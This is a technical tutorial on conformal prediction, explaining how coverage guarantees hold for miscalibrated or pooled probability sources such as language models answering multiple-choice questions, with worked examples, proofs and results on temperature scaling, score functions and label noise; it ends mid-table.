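# Conformal prediction with miscalibrated or mixed sources: what coverage guarantees survive

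## Prediction sets, calibrated probabilities and pooled opinions

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that expresses a predictive model's uncertainty as a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that contains the true one with a probability the user picks beforehand, such as 90% or 95%. The method works with any model, but a model that fits the data poorly produces larger sets than an accurate one (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

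Suppose a language model answers a multiple-choice question with ten options, A to J, and gives option C a probability of 0.99. A company's software must then either act on C or pass the question to a person. If a wrong action costs fifty times as much as a person's check, acting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of error is below 2%. An error rate of 1% would meet that condition, but the model's reported probability may not match its accuracy. If the model is right on only 86% of the questions where it reports 0.99, acting costs on average seven times as much as asking a person.

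Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, study this decision with real language models, mostly on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option exam questions in professional subjects. They prompt each model to write out a probability for every option because many commercial models do not expose their internal probabilities. Their system acts when the prediction set contains exactly one option and otherwise escalates, handing the case to a person.

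### Calibrated probabilities

A source is whatever produces the probabilities: one model, one version or setting of a model, or a group of models. A source is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Among all the questions where it gives its top answer 0.8, that answer should be right 80% of the time. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, use the word confidence for the probability of the top answer, and they define overconfidence by the inequality

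P(top answer is correct | confidence = p) < p,

with a significant margin between the two sides. A miscalibrated source can also err in the other direction, but neural networks are more often overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a network's depth and width and some common training techniques all influence its calibration.

The usual check is a reliability diagram, which groups held-out questions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The table below shows the same comparison, using invented figures for a model that answered 1,000 questions.

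| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| 90–98% | 200 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 98–100% | 300 | 99% | 86% | 13 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. It is the average of the gaps, ignoring their sign, with each row weighted by its number of questions:

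ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | share correct_b − average confidence_b |.

For the table, this gives 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 13 = 11.5 percentage points, or 0.115. A perfectly calibrated source scores zero.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful probabilities. The model in the table gets 732 of the 1,000 questions right. If it assigned 73.2% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but those confidences wouldn't help anyone choose which questions to escalate. Forecasters therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning probabilities concentrated on few outcomes. ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between rows. In this form, it checks only the top answer, so the probabilities of the other nine options could be badly wrong without changing it. This matters here because a prediction set is built from the probabilities of all ten options.

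The most common repair is temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score for each option, called a logit and written z, and then applies the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before that step:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and raising T above 1 moves them closer together. In the ten-option case, suppose C has probability 0.99 and the other nine options share the remaining 0.01 equally, so that C is 891 times as probable as any one of them. Dividing the logits by 2 reduces that ratio to its square root, about 30, and lowers the probability of C to 0.77. At T = 1.5, the probability of C is 0.91. If a model writes its probabilities as text, their logarithms can be used as the logits, provided that none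 of the probabilities is zero.

An analyst chooses T on labelled examples by minimising either ECE or the negative log-likelihood, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Dabah and Tirer minimised ECE for six pairings of an image classifier with a dataset. The best T ranged from 1.02 to 1.80, so all six were overconfident, though one only barely.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options, so it cannot change accuracy. If C is wrong, it remains the top answer at 0.77. The same T applies to every question, so a model that is overconfident in law and underconfident in mathematics will stay miscalibrated in at least one of them. Guo and colleagues nonetheless found the method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, and they conclude in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that it is the simplest and fastest of the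 methods they tried, and often the best.

### The split conformal recipe

Conformal prediction leaves the probabilities unchanged and uses labelled examples to decide how far down the list of options a set must reach. The most common form is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and others. It splits the data, using one part to build the source and another to set the threshold. The user chooses a permitted miss rate α, for a target coverage of 1 − α, and then proceeds as follows.

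1. Fix the source. This includes the model's version, its prompt, its temperature T and, if several models contribute, the rule that combines them.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that says how badly candidate answer y fits case x according to the source. Higher means worse.
3. Run the source on n labelled examples that played no part in step 1, and compute the score of the true answer in each. These examples are the calibration data.
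4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold, written q̂.
5. For a new case, compute the score of every candidate and keep each one whose score is at or below q̂.

"Calibration data" is a confusing name because using the data does not calibrate the source. The source's probabilities are as overconfident after step 5 as they were in step 1. Dabah and Tirer instead call the examples in step 3 the "CP set", and they keep these separate from the examples they use to fit T. The separation matters because tuning T on the CP set could make its scores look better than those of new cases.

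Suppose n = 19 and α = 0.1, and let the score be one minus the probability of the candidate. The model answers nineteen held-out questions, and the scores of the true answers, in order, are

0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.19, 0.23, 0.28, 0.36, 0.45, 0.62, 0.78, 0.93, 0.99.

The last of these comes from a question where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.01. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.93, so a candidate enters the set if its probability is at least 0.07. On the question where C has 0.99, the set is {C}. On another question, the model might give A 0.56, D 0.21, F 0.12, B 0.05 and each of the other six options 0.01. The set is then {A, D, F}, and a person who receives the case weighs three options instead of ten.

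The extra 1 in n + 1 stands for the new case. It slightly raises the threshold, which makes the set less likely to exclude the true answer. The effect is large when there are few calibration examples. For n = 8 and α = 0.1, the threshold would be the 9th smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all ten options. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration examples for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

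### Three ways to score a candidate

Any score function gives the same coverage guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using conformal prediction, because a poor score produces sets too large to be useful. Three scores for classification are common in the literature.

The simplest score is the one in the example, s(x, y) = 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the source's probability for candidate y. It is called LAC, for least ambiguous set-valued classifier. If the probabilities were exactly right, LAC would give the smallest possible sets on average. It applies one cut-off to every question, easy or hard, and Dabah and Tirer note that this makes its coverage within particular groups of cases worse.

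Adaptive prediction sets (APS) are meant to improve on that. A candidate's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the options ranked above it. The set is built by adding options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the threshold, so it is larger for hard questions and smaller for easy ones.

Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for low rank because APS sets can include a long tail of improbable options. The RAPS score of a candidate at position L in the sorted list is its APS score plus λ · max(L − k, 0). The user chooses k, the number of positions without a penalty, and λ, the penalty added for each position after that.

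For the question whose set was {A, D, F}, the scores with λ = 0.1 and k = 2 are these.

| Candidate | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| F | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| fifth in rank | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

The columns are not comparable with one another, because each score needs its own threshold from its own run through steps 3 and 4.

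APS can produce an empty set even when the model is very confident. On the question where the model gives C a probability of 0.99, the APS score of C is also 0.99, so a threshold of 0.95 would exclude every answer, including C. Researchers often use a randomised version that counts only a random fraction of the candidate's own probability, which makes empty sets rarer in such cases. Dabah and Tirer use the randomised versions of both APS and RAPS in their experiments.

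### Pooling several opinions

The source in step 1 may be a group. If three models each give a probability for every option, a pooling rule can merge the three lists into one, and the recipe then runs on the merged list as if a single model had produced it. The linear pool is a weighted average:

P(y) = w₁P₁(y) + w₂P₂(y) + … + w_N P_N(y).

The logarithmic pool, also called geometric, multiplies instead:

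P(y) = c · P₁(y)^w₁ · P₂(y)^w₂ · … · P_N(y)^w_N.

In both formulas, the weights w are non-negative and sum to one, and c is the constant that makes the pooled probabilities sum to one.

Statisticians devised both rules before machine learning, for panels of human experts. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) date the linear pool back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, say it may go back to Laplace. They refer readers who want a comparison of the two pools to *Combining Probability Distributions*, Genest and Zidek's (1986) survey of methods for aggregating expert opinion.

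The rules differ most when the sources disagree. Suppose one model gives C a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine options, while a second gives A 0.82, C 0.10 and each of the other eight options 0.01. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.55 for C and 0.41 for A. The logarithmic pool gives 0.85 for C and 0.08 for A, because it multiplies the models' probabilities and the first model's probability for A is close to zero. If any source with positive weight gives an option a probability of exactly zero, the logarithmic pool does too.

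Neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool is right in general. Under the linear pool, the pooled probability of an option depends only on the probability each source gave that option. Dietrich and List accept this as a fair procedure but argue that it has no justification as a way of tracking the truth. When all sources receive the same new evidence, the logarithmic pool gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling, a property Dietrich and List find better motivated. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* derives the logarithmic pool from this property and some regularity conditions, though Dietrich and List consider those conditions technical and not compelling in themselves. They also point out that both rules fail when several experts each arrive at 0.9 from separate private evidence. The group then has grounds for a probability above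 0.9, but any averaging rule returns 0.9.

Wang, Xie and colleagues use the linear pool with equal weights, mainly because learning the weights would need more labelled data. Pooling does not in general produce calibrated probabilities, even when the sources are calibrated, but conformal prediction does not require calibrated probabilities.

### What the recipe guarantees

The recipe requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed set, as when an analyst shuffles a bank of questions and splits it between calibration and test data. Exchangeable examples can still depend on one another. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two yes-or-no variables that differ three times out of four. Knowing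 one helps predict the other, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Exchangeability fails if the calibration questions come from chemistry and the new ones from law, or if the provider replaces the model after the user has set the threshold.

Under exchangeability, the prediction set for a new case contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is called marginal coverage because the probability is averaged over all the cases that might arrive and all the calibration samples that might be drawn. With 19 calibration examples and a 90% target, an unlucky draw can leave the actual coverage well below 90%, but other draws give coverage above 90%, which keeps the average on target.

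Because the guarantee averages over cases, it can hold in full while one in seven of the most confident one-answer sets is wrong, which matters to anyone deciding whether to act. In the reliability table, the model was wrong on 42 of the 300 questions where its confidence was 98% or more. On each of those 42, the other nine options shared at most 0.02 of the probability, below the cut-off of 0.07, so the set contained only the wrong answer. A target of 90% allows about 100 misses in 1,000 questions, so it can still be met if the other 700 questions add no more than 58. The recipe does not guarantee 90% conditional coverage, where conditional coverage is the probability that the set contains the truth within a given group of cases, such as these 300 questions.

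## Why coverage does not depend on calibrated scores

Marginal coverage holds even when sources are overconfident because its proof uses only the order of the scores, which need not be calibrated probabilities.

### The rank argument

Let S₁, …, S_n be the scores of the true answers in the calibration data, and let S_{n+1} be the score of the true answer in the new case. We don't know S_{n+1} when we build the set, but the argument only requires that it exist. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so that the threshold q̂ is the kth smallest of the first n scores. Assume for now that k is at most n and that no two scores are equal.

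1. One fixed function s turns each case and its true answer into a score. If the n+1 cases are exchangeable, their n+1 scores are exchangeable too.
2. Sort all n+1 scores together. Since reordering the cases doesn't change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks.
3. The new score is at or below q̂ exactly when its rank is k or lower. With such a rank, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so the kth smallest calibration score lies above it. With a rank above k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and so does q̂.
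4. The set contains the true answer exactly when S_{n+1} ≤ q̂, which therefore has probability k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this is at least 1−α.

In the example with 19 calibration questions and a 90% target, k is 18. The new score has 20 possible ranks, and the set misses the true answer only if the score ranks 19th or 20th. The chance of that is 2 in 20.

The same argument gives an upper bound, because rounding up adds less than one to k:

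1 − α ≤ k/(n+1) < 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

With 20 calibration examples instead of 19, k is 19 and coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. With 999 examples, coverage is at most 0.1 percentage points above the target.

Ties between scores don't affect the lower bound on coverage, but they can push coverage above the upper bound. For example, if a source gives each of ten options a probability of 0.1, every option on every question scores 0.9. The threshold is then also 0.9, so every set contains all ten options and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues account for ties by adding to the upper bound the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. That probability may not be small for language models that write out their probabilities, since they tend to use round numbers. A randomised version of the recipe avoids the problem.

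There is an equivalent way to build the set, which treats each candidate as a hypothesis to test. The conformal p-value of a candidate y is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x, y)) / (n + 1),

and the set contains every candidate whose p-value exceeds α. On the earlier question with the set {A, D, F}, option D had a score of 0.79. Two of the nineteen calibration scores are at least that high, so its p-value is 3/20, or 0.15, and D stays in. Only one calibration score is as high as B's 0.95, so B has a p-value of 0.10 and drops out. These numbers are not probabilities that D or B is correct. They only describe how unusual the candidate's score would be among the scores of true answers.

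### Scores with no information in them

Suppose the source gives each option a random score between 0 and 1, regardless of the question. The scores of the true answers are then also random and exchangeable, so the four steps still hold. With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, the set contains the true answer 90% of the time. It also contains each wrong answer 90% of the time, so its coverage is correct, but it is nearly useless because it includes nine of the ten options on average.

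An overconfident model lies between this extreme and an accurate model. When it is confidently wrong, it gives the true answer a low probability and therefore a high score. If that happens often in the calibration data, q̂ rises until the sets miss only the permitted share of true answers. This adjustment depends on the distribution of the true answers' scores, whether or not the model's probabilities are accurate. *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration* (2025) describes split conformal prediction as suitable for any prediction rule, even a "possibly highly unreliable" one. The sets can still be very large, because the upper bound limits only their coverage.

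The prediction sets depend only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score by its square, or by any other strictly increasing function of itself, therefore leaves every set unchanged, even if the new scores no longer resemble probabilities. Temperature scaling can change the sets because its effect on one option's probability depends on the probabilities of the other options, so it can reorder scores across questions.

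### What one calibration sample delivers

The guarantee averages over calibration samples, but a company draws only one sample, computes one threshold from it and uses that threshold on thousands of cases. The realised coverage is the long-run share of those cases that the prediction sets cover.

For independent cases with a continuous distribution of scores, its distribution is known exactly. Let F(t) be the share of all cases in which the true answer has a score of at most t. The realised coverage is then F(q̂). Applying F to a randomly drawn score gives a number spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so F(q̂) behaves like the kth smallest of n uniform random numbers. That quantity has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, with

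mean = k/(n+1) and variance = k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)).

For n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90 and realised coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or about 3 percentage points. Realised coverage falls below 90% in about 46% of calibration samples.

| Calibration examples | Rank k | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
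|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 90% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 99 | 90 | 90% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | 900 | 90% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

 

When the target is 90%, measured coverage can easily come out at 86% by chance. With 99 calibration examples, the threshold contributes 3 points of sampling error, and a test on 500 further cases adds about 1.3 points.

A user who wants high coverage from most calibration samples, not just on average, can pick a higher rank. Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2024), in *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction*, state the result for any rank r: mean coverage is at least r/(n+1), and realised coverage is distributed at least as favourably as Beta(r, n−r+1). Both statements are exact when no scores tie. With 99 examples, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives realised coverage of at least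 90% in about 97% of calibration samples, but the prediction sets are larger because mean coverage rises to 95%. Guarantees of this form have two parameters, the permitted miss rate and the permitted chance that a calibration sample leads to a higher one. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use the same form for the error rate of one-answer sets under a fixed calibration sample.

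These results need independent cases. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that it doesn't ensure that realised coverage settles near the target as n grows. They also construct an example for full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate answer instead of splitting the data. With continuous features, their score function satisfies the average guarantee, but with probability close to α the sample leads to a realised coverage of zero. The score function is deliberately artificial, and split conformal prediction on independent data rules out this behaviour.

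### What the proof needs

Step 1 of the proof applies one fixed function to all n+1 cases, so it fails if the user chooses the source after looking at the calibration data. For example, if a model has memorised the calibration questions and gives each of their true answers a probability of 1, all n scores are zero and so is q̂. The prediction set for a new case then contains the true answer only if the model gives that answer a probability of exactly 1.

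Choosing among models can cause a milder version of the same failure, even if each model would have guaranteed coverage on its own. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise on why coverage is no longer guaranteed when a user computes two models' errors on the calibration set and keeps the better one. The choice depends on the calibration examples but not on the new case, so it favours the model that happened to do well on those examples. For example, a user might compare twenty equally good prompts with independent scores, using 99 calibration questions and a 90% target. If the user keeps the prompt with the lowest threshold because it gives the smallest sets, realised coverage is the lowest of twenty draws from Beta(90, 10), typically about 84%. Comparing the prompts on separate examples and calibrating only the chosen one restores the guarantee.

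The calibration cases must also resemble the cases in deployment. If a threshold of 0.93 comes from chemistry questions and the new questions are about law, the sets contain the true answer only as often as it scores 0.93 or less, and the chemistry data don't guarantee any minimum for that rate.

Users can sometimes anticipate how deployment data will differ from calibration data and build that difference into the calibration set. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to mislead the model. Qian and Xing also alter the calibration inputs and find that coverage under attack changes steadily in one direction as these alterations get stronger. A suitable calibration attack kept coverage within a chosen tolerance over a range of attack strengths at test time. This approach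 requires knowing roughly what the deployment cases will look like.

### Wrong labels in the calibration data

The third requirement is correct labels. If some recorded answers are wrong, the rank argument still shows that, with probability at least 1−α, the set contains the answer that the same labelling process would have recorded for the new case. If that recorded answer differs from the true answer with probability ε, the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1−α−ε. With a 90% target and 5% wrong labels, coverage of the true answer is at least 85%.

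Wrong calibration labels usually raise coverage. The model typically gives a wrong label a low probability, so that label has a high score and raises the threshold. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues tested this in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), using CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images with labels from about 50 annotators each. They treated the majority vote as the truth and calibrated on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with it on about 5% of the images. Coverage of the majority vote rose from 90% to about 93%, and the prediction sets grew.

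For purely random errors, the size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose that, with probability β, a label drawn at random from all K options replaces the true one, regardless of the case. Then

P(recorded label in set) = (1 − β) · P(true answer in set) + β · (average set size / K).

The left side is about 1−α. With α = 0.1, β = 0.05, ten options and an average of 1.5 options per set, the true answer is in the set about 94% of the time. Random errors therefore raise coverage whenever the average set contains less than a fraction 1−α of the options, which is true of any useful source.

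Label errors that follow a pattern can lower coverage. Einbinder and colleagues simulated ten classes with 5% wrong labels. Random flips raised coverage to around 94% for a classifier that knew the true probabilities of the noisy labels, and flips between commonly confused classes also raised it. Coverage fell when the errors turned the rarest classes into the most frequent one, though it fell less with APS than with LAC. The researchers consider this pattern plausible in medicine, where an annotator may overlook a rare abnormality and record the case as normal.

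The worst case is when the labels share the model's mistakes, for example because a similar model produced them. A wrong label then has a low score, and the sets may contain it and leave out the true label. If this happens in all of the 5% of cases with wrong labels, and the sets contain the recorded label exactly 90% of the time, they contain the true label 85% of the time, which is the lower limit above.

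Einbinder and colleagues conclude that users can generally leave noisy labels uncorrected, except with unusual data or adversarial noise. Their own theory is less reassuring, since for any labelling process with errors they prove that some score function reduces coverage below what clean labels would give. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, make the dependence on the scores explicit. They study a version of the recipe with a separate threshold for each class, and they define for class j

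Δ_j(t) = P(s(X, j) ≤ t | true class is j) − P(s(X, j) ≤ t | recorded class is j).

Coverage for class j is at least 1−α plus the average of Δ_j at the threshold, so noise raises coverage where Δ_j is positive and can lower it where Δ_j is negative. Sesia and colleagues prove that Δ_j is never negative under two conditions. The errors must depend only on the true class and not on the case's other features, and the model must tend to give class j lower scores on cases that belong to j than on cases from any other class. They concede that it is unclear how to check the condition on the model in practice.

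Users can correct for label noise if they know how often each class is mislabeled as each other class. Sesia and colleagues estimate Δ_j from the noisy data and adjust the threshold to cancel it, which restores the guarantee without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would give when labels flip at random at a known rate. If the rate is unknown, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that users can estimate it well enough from the noisy training data.

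Correcting for known label noise helps more by making prediction sets smaller than by making them safer. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) compares ordinary APS with such a correction on Californian census data with a noise level of 0.2. The correction reduced coverage from 93.1% to 90.7% and the average set size from 1.54 to 1.47 classes. These corrections don't help much when annotators err mainly on hard cases, because they assume that errors depend only on the true class.

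### Coverage for every individual case

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee averages over easy and hard cases. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage on each individual question unless its sets are practically uninformative. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved early versions of this result.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for features with a continuous distribution, where no exact case has positive probability. They consider a method that guarantees coverage of 1−α on every case under every distribution, together with any case x and any candidate answer y, however absurd. They then change the distribution slightly, so that with a tiny probability ε the case is x and its true answer is y. Under the new distribution, y is the true answer whenever x appears, so the method must include y in the set for x with probability at least 1−α.

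A sample of n examples from the world with the planted case contains that case with probability at most nε, which is 0.1% for 1,000 examples and an ε of one in a million. When the sample doesn't contain it, the data look the same in both worlds. The method must therefore also include y in the set for x in the original world, with probability at least 1−α−nε. Because ε can be as small as we like and y was arbitrary, each candidate must be in the set with probability at least 1−α. For a ten-option question and a 90% target, the set must contain at least nine options on average, which is no better than random scores would give.

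The theorem's conclusion applies to every continuous distribution of features, so it also rules out a method that gives small sets on well-behaved data and large ones only on awkward data. Exam questions are text, not continuous quantities, but the practical obstacle is the same. The calibration data almost never contain the exact question that arrives next, so they hold no direct evidence about the source's errors on it.

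A user can ask for a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage (α = 10%) in every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases, without naming the groups in advance. Running the ordinary recipe with a miss rate of αδ is enough, because even if all the misses fell into one such group, they would make up at most a share α of it. The 300 highly confident questions in the earlier reliability table were 30% of the total, so a marginal target of 97% would guarantee at least 90% coverage among cases like them, but it would make the sets larger everywhere. Foygel Barber and colleagues studied this weaker guarantee in detail.

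If the user chooses the groups beforehand, a separate threshold for each group gives the full coverage guarantee within that group. Exchangeable cases remain exchangeable within a fixed group, so the rank argument still applies. The groups can be subjects, such as chemistry and law, or ranges of the model's confidence.

The groups can also be the true classes. This matters in diagnosis, for example, where a method could meet its overall target while missing most cases of a rare disease. The user doesn't know the new case's class, so the method compares each candidate class only with calibration examples of that class. Each group or class then needs enough calibration examples of its own. At a 90% target, a disease with fewer than nine has an infinite threshold, so it appears in every patient's prediction set.

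## How miscalibration changes the size of the sets

A miscalibrated source still meets its coverage target, so the usual harm from miscalibration is larger sets. Some distortions of the probabilities don't change the sets at all, while others can expand every set from one option to ten.

### Distortions that change nothing

The prediction sets depend only on the order of the scores, so applying the same strictly increasing function g to every score leaves the sets unchanged. The threshold q̂ becomes g(q̂), and g(s) ≤ g(q̂) exactly when s ≤ q̂.

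With LAC, this means that a source can distort all its probabilities by one common increasing function without changing any set. If there are K options, K is at least three, and the distorted numbers must still sum to one on every question, that function has to be

g(p) = a · p + (1 − a)/K, with 0 < a ≤ 1,

which blends the source's probabilities with an even split over the options. (With the other options held fixed, g(p₁) + g(p₂) can depend only on p₁ + p₂, and that forces an increasing g to be a straight line.) With ten options and a = 0.5, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.545. A source that was well calibrated before the blend is now badly underconfident, but its LAC sets are identical.

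Two-option questions allow many more harmless distortions, including temperature scaling. If one option has probability p, scaling turns it into

p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

With two classes, the temperature-scaled probability depends only on the original probability p, rises with p, and follows the same formula for both options on every question. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change a LAC set if the user recomputes the threshold at the same T. At T = 2, for example, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and so does a cut-off of 0.9. This result does not apply if T changes after the threshold is set. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that such a change alters the procedure that generates the scores.

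With three or more options, the scaled probability of a candidate also depends on how its rivals share the rest. Compare a candidate answer on each of two three-option questions:

| | Candidate | Rivals | Candidate at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry question | 0.48 | 0.51 and 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Law question | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.41 |

A cut-off of 0.49 admits only the law candidate before scaling, but a cut-off of 0.44 admits only the chemistry candidate afterwards. This happens because raising T moves probability from the leading options to the weaker ones. In chemistry, the loss is split between two leading options, while in law it all comes from the candidate.

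*On training locally adaptive CP* (2023) draws the same distinction for numerical predictions: using one monotone function for all cases leaves the intervals unchanged, but using a function that varies with the case may change them. If the function is increasing within each case, it still preserves the order of the options there, so the set still contains the top options from the same list, though it may include more or fewer of them.

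Laplante (2026), in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*, uses this freedom to even out coverage. The method replaces each score with its estimated rank among the scores that cases with the same features would produce. If the estimate were exact and the scores continuous, the ranks would have the same distribution for every case. Laplante proves that, for independent data, scores have the same distribution for every case if and only if coverage is the same for every case at every sample size and α. Temperature scaling has only one parameter and isn't designed to even out coverage, but it can also shift coverage from some groups of cases to others.

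### When confident errors outnumber the permitted misses

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.99 on every ten-option question, splits the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine, and is right 85% of the time. With LAC, the true answer scores 0.01 on 85% of the calibration questions and about 0.999 on the other 15%.

At α = 0.2, the threshold is the 80th percentile of the calibration scores, which is 0.01. Every set contains only the top answer, and coverage is 85%. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th percentile, which falls among the confident errors and equals 0.999. Every option other than the top one has this score, so every set contains all ten options and coverage is 100%. Breaking the ties at random, by keeping each of the nine lower options a third of the time, would reduce the average set size to four options and coverage to 90%.

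Closing the gap between the model's 0.99 confidence and its 85% accuracy doesn't change the sets in this example. A temperature of about 1.73 lowers 0.99 to 0.85 and brings the expected calibration error to zero. But because the model reports the same list of probabilities on every question, scaling applies the same increasing function to every score, so the sets still hold one option at α = 0.2 and ten at α = 0.1.

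Suppose another source is also right about 85% of the time but assigns higher probabilities to its top answers on easy questions than on hard ones. On 700 of 1,000 questions, it assigns 0.98 to its top answer, which is correct on 686. On the other 300, it assigns 0.55 to one option, which is correct on 165, and 0.35 to a second, which is correct on 105. At α = 0.1, LAC's cut-off is 0.35, so the sets have one option on the easy questions and two on the hard ones, an average of 1.3. Applying T = 0.5 makes this source overconfident on the hard questions, where it assigns 0.71 to a top answer that is correct 55% of the time, but the sets don't change.

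The size of LAC sets therefore depends on how often the true answer receives a very low probability. If the share of such questions is below α, these confident errors fall within the allowed misses, so the sets stay small and some contain only a wrong answer. If the share is above α, the threshold has to rise far enough for the sets to include some of those true answers. The same threshold applies to every question, so the sets can also grow on questions that the model answers correctly.

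### Temperature scaling on image classifiers

Dabah and Tirer were among the first to measure how recalibration changes the sets. They used ResNet and DenseNet networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. In their main experiment, they fitted the temperature on a random 10% of the validation images, set the threshold on another 10% and tested on the rest, repeating this 100 times. They also measured a class gap, the difference between actual and target coverage averaged over the 5% of classes where it is largest.

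The table gives their results for α = 0.1, with values before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset and network | T | LAC size | APS size | RAPS size | APS class gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
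| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 5.0 → 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 1.80 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 0.94 → 1.05 | 3.0 → 2.2 |

Marginal coverage stayed within 0.1 points of the target throughout. LAC sets hardly changed, but APS sets grew in all six pairings, by as much as 75%. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, the increase came from about a third of the images rather than from a few extreme ones. Half of the images kept the same set size, and a small minority received a slightly smaller set.

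The CIFAR-10 networks are right about 95% of the time, so sets containing little more than the top answer already meet a 90% coverage target. Temperature scaling keeps a correct top answer in first place. Dabah and Tirer therefore argue that it affects coverage only through misclassified images, and these networks misclassify few.

Raising T can enlarge APS sets even though it lowers the APS threshold. Dabah and Tirer prove that a higher T reduces the total probability of the top L options for every L below the number of classes, unless all the options are equally probable. This lowers the scores in the calibration data, and therefore the threshold. It also lowers the scores of the candidates in a new case, and the set grows if those scores fall more than the threshold does.

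Suppose the threshold comes from a hard calibration question where the model gives three options probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.27, and the other seven share 0.04. The true answer ranks third, so its score without randomisation is 0.96. At T = 2, this falls to 0.76. On a more typical new question, the model gives A 0.94, B 0.03 and each of the other eight options 0.00375. If the hard question still sets the threshold after scaling, the scores compare as follows.

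| | Raw | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.960 | 0.762 |
| A | 0.940 | 0.594 |
| B | 0.970 | 0.700 |
| third in rank | 0.974 | 0.737 |
| fourth in rank | 0.978 | 0.775 |

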